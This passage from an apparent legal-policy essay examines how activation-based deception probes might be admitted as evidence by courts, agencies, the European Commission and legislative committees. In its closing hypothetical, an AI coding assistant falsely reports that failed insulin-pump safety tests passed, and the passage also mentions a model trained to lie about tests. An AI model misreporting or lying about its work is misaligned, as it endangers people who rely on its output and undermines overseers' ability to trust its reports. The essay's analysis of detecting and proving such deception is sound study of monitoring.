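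A probe's reading belongs to both categories, because it is about an AI system and a trained classifier produced it. The new draft's definition of artificial intelligence includes any machine-based system that makes predictions towards goals set by people, which would seem to cover a probe. Rule 707 would apply if a technician who couldn't explain the probe printed its score, whereas Rule 702 would already apply if an interpretability researcher testified about the score.

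Tools that describe activations in English fit the draft even more clearly, because they are AI systems that write about other AI systems. An expert might also use a language model to label features. Baker Botts reports that only a few courts have considered how much of an expert's prompts and other AI work can enter the record.

Although Rule 707 may never take effect, the committee's note to the new draft is a useful checklist for judging a probe. Furman's report lists what a judge would usually consider:

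- whether the data that went into the system, including its training data, represent the people or situations in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing side can get access to it, for example through research licences
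- whether the opposing side has enough information about how and why it works

The note also says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability is unproven. The party offering the result can still establish reliability with validation studies that show a low error rate. A simple probe is a borderline case, because anyone can follow its arithmetic but perhaps nobody knows why a particular combination of activations is associated with deception. A party offering probe evidence would probably have to rely on validation studies.

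The committee warns about "function creep", which means using a system for purposes its makers did not intend. The National Academies' handbook likewise tells judges to ask whether a model was designed for its use in court. Developers mostly use probes to choose which transcripts their staff should read. A probe with many false alarms can be good at that and still be poor evidence about a single reply.

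The notice requirement would only partly solve the problem of private testing. A developer would have to warn the other side before using a probe's reading at trial, but it could still test in secret and give notice of only the favorable readings.

A proposal in Ontario, described in Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), would require parties to disclose the AI system they used, how its makers trained it, and the prompts. If the other side challenged the evidence as inauthentic, the party offering it would have to show that its value as proof probably exceeds its prejudicial effect. This is stricter than Rule 403, which admits evidence unless the harm substantially outweighs the value. The Toronto Lawyers' Association thought existing rules could already deal with AI evidence.

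### Agencies, the European Commission and legislatures

Outside the courts there is often no judge to screen the evidence, and the standard of proof varies with what the body is deciding.

| Decision-maker | Who screens the evidence first | How sure the decision-maker has to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US civil jury | A judge, under Rules 702 and 403 | More likely than not |
| US criminal jury | A judge, under the same rules | Beyond reasonable doubt |
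| FTC issuing a complaint | Nobody | "Reason to believe" that a company broke the law |
| US agency ruling after a formal hearing | The hearing officer, mainly for relevance and repetition | More likely than not |
| European Commission fining an AI developer | Nobody, though the developer may reply and appeal | The AI Act sets no explicit standard |
| Legislative committee | Nobody | No standard |

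A US agency can use a probe's flag to start an investigation or file a complaint even when the flag is far from good enough for a jury. To rule against a company after a formal hearing, the agency usually has to find the violation more likely than not, as the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). Civil trials usually use the same standard, but the agency can meet it with evidence that a trial judge might exclude.

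A court that reviews the agency's findings usually asks only whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a government expert on the job market refused to hand over the private survey data behind her estimates. The Supreme Court held that her testimony could still count as adequate evidence. By analogy, an agency might be able to rely on a developer's testimony about a private probe without seeing the data, although the developer's refusal to share it would be a reason to trust the testimony less.

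An agency that sues in federal court has to satisfy Rule 702 like any other party. Agencies will have to do this more often after *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a defendant has the right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks financial penalties for fraud.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Unlike US plaintiffs, it may evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer is following the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The provision does not mention activations, but "technical means"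 may be broad enough to include them.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that refuses the European Commission access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore examine a model that otherwise only its developer can look inside. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to reduce serious risks, so a probe's reading would matter as a sign that a developer had missed or ignored a risk, not as proof that the model lied.

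The Act does not say how certain the Commission must be. In competition cases, which also involve large fines, EU courts have required precise and consistent evidence and given companies the benefit of the doubt. They might do the same in AI cases. They have no close equivalent of Rule 702 and generally judge evidence by its credibility.

Legislators can act on a risk without finding that anything has happened. A 10% chance that a widely used model deceives its users may be a good reason to require cheap tests but not to ban the model. Weak evidence can therefore justify a law even if nobody over-trusts the evidence. A legislative committee can still over-trust evidence, and its main protection is its choice of witnesses. If it invites only the developer, perhaps nobody will ask how often the probe is wrong.

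### One probe result, three uses

Suppose a company uses an AI coding assistant to update the software in its insulin pumps. The assistant reports that all the safety tests passed, although two failed. A patient gets an overdose and sues both the pump company and the assistant's developer.

Before the accident, the developer had collected 1,000 replies in which the assistant wrongly reported that tests had passed. Its deception probe flagged 150 of them. After the accident, the developer ran the same probe on the disputed reply, and the probe did not flag it. On a version of the model that the developer had trained to lie about tests, the probe caught 70% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest mistakes.

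If those rates hold in ordinary use, about 203 of the 1,000 false reports were lies. The probe would flag 142 of those lies and 8 of the 797 honest mistakes, for a total of 150 flags. The other 61 or so lies would be among the 850 replies that passed, so if the disputed reply is typical of those, there is a 7% chance that it was a lie. But nobody knows whether the rates hold, and the table shows what the same 150 flags would mean if they don't.

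| Lies caught | Honest mistakes flagged | Lies among the 1,000 false reports | Chance that the disputed reply was a lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1% | 203 | 7% |
| 30% | 1% | 483 | 40% |
| 70% | 10% | 83 | 3% |

**The patient** can use the test log to prove that the report was false. She would use the 150 flags mainly to show that the developer knew the assistant might be lying to customers, and a judge could admit them for that purpose without ruling on the probe's reliability. To prove that the assistant does lie, she would also need an expert who could satisfy Rule 702.

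The probe would not help her argue that the developer should have used it to block such replies, since it passed the reply that led to her injury. A better argument is that the developer should have compared each report with the test log, which would have caught the false report without a probe.

She also has to get hold of the results. In a US lawsuit, the developer would normally have to hand over the earlier test if she asked for it. If its lawyers ordered the later test to prepare for the case, the developer could probably keep those results private unless it wanted to use them. A new EU directive on product liability covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026. Under the directive, if a developer refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective.

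**The developer** would offer the pass to show that the disputed reply was an honest mistake. This doesn't answer the claim that the product was defective, because an honest mistake can cause an overdose as easily as a lie can. The pass helps only against the claim about knowledge, by suggesting that the problem found in the earlier test didn't cause the accident.

The judge would want to know how many probes the developer had tried and whether it had reported all of them. Semrau's prosecutors could not repeat his scans, but the judge could let the patient's expert rerun the probe and try others. If the developer refused, the judge would have a good reason to exclude the result. The patient's lawyer could also argue that a probe reliable enough to clear this reply is reliable enough to show that the assistant had lied on about 200 occasions. The developer could not easily attack the earlier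 result without weakening the later one.

**A legislative committee** might hear from a journalist, a rival company or the patient that "a probe flagged 150 of 1,000 replies as deceptive". Nobody would have to explain that the developer had chosen the 1,000 replies because they were false. If they came from 500,000 reports, of which 203 were lies, the assistant lied in about 1 report in 2,500. A committee member who said it lies 15% of the time would be exaggerating by a factor of about 370. The developer could mislead the committee in the other direction by mentioning only that the disputed reply had passed.

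How much this matters depends on the bill. Every row of the table would equally support a bill requiring coding assistants to check their reports against test logs, because a false report is dangerous whether or not it is a lie. But if the bill required developers to run deception probes and publish the number of lies found, the committee would have to decide what to do with a number that could be 83 or 483, depending on error rates the developer had measured only on a model trained to lie.
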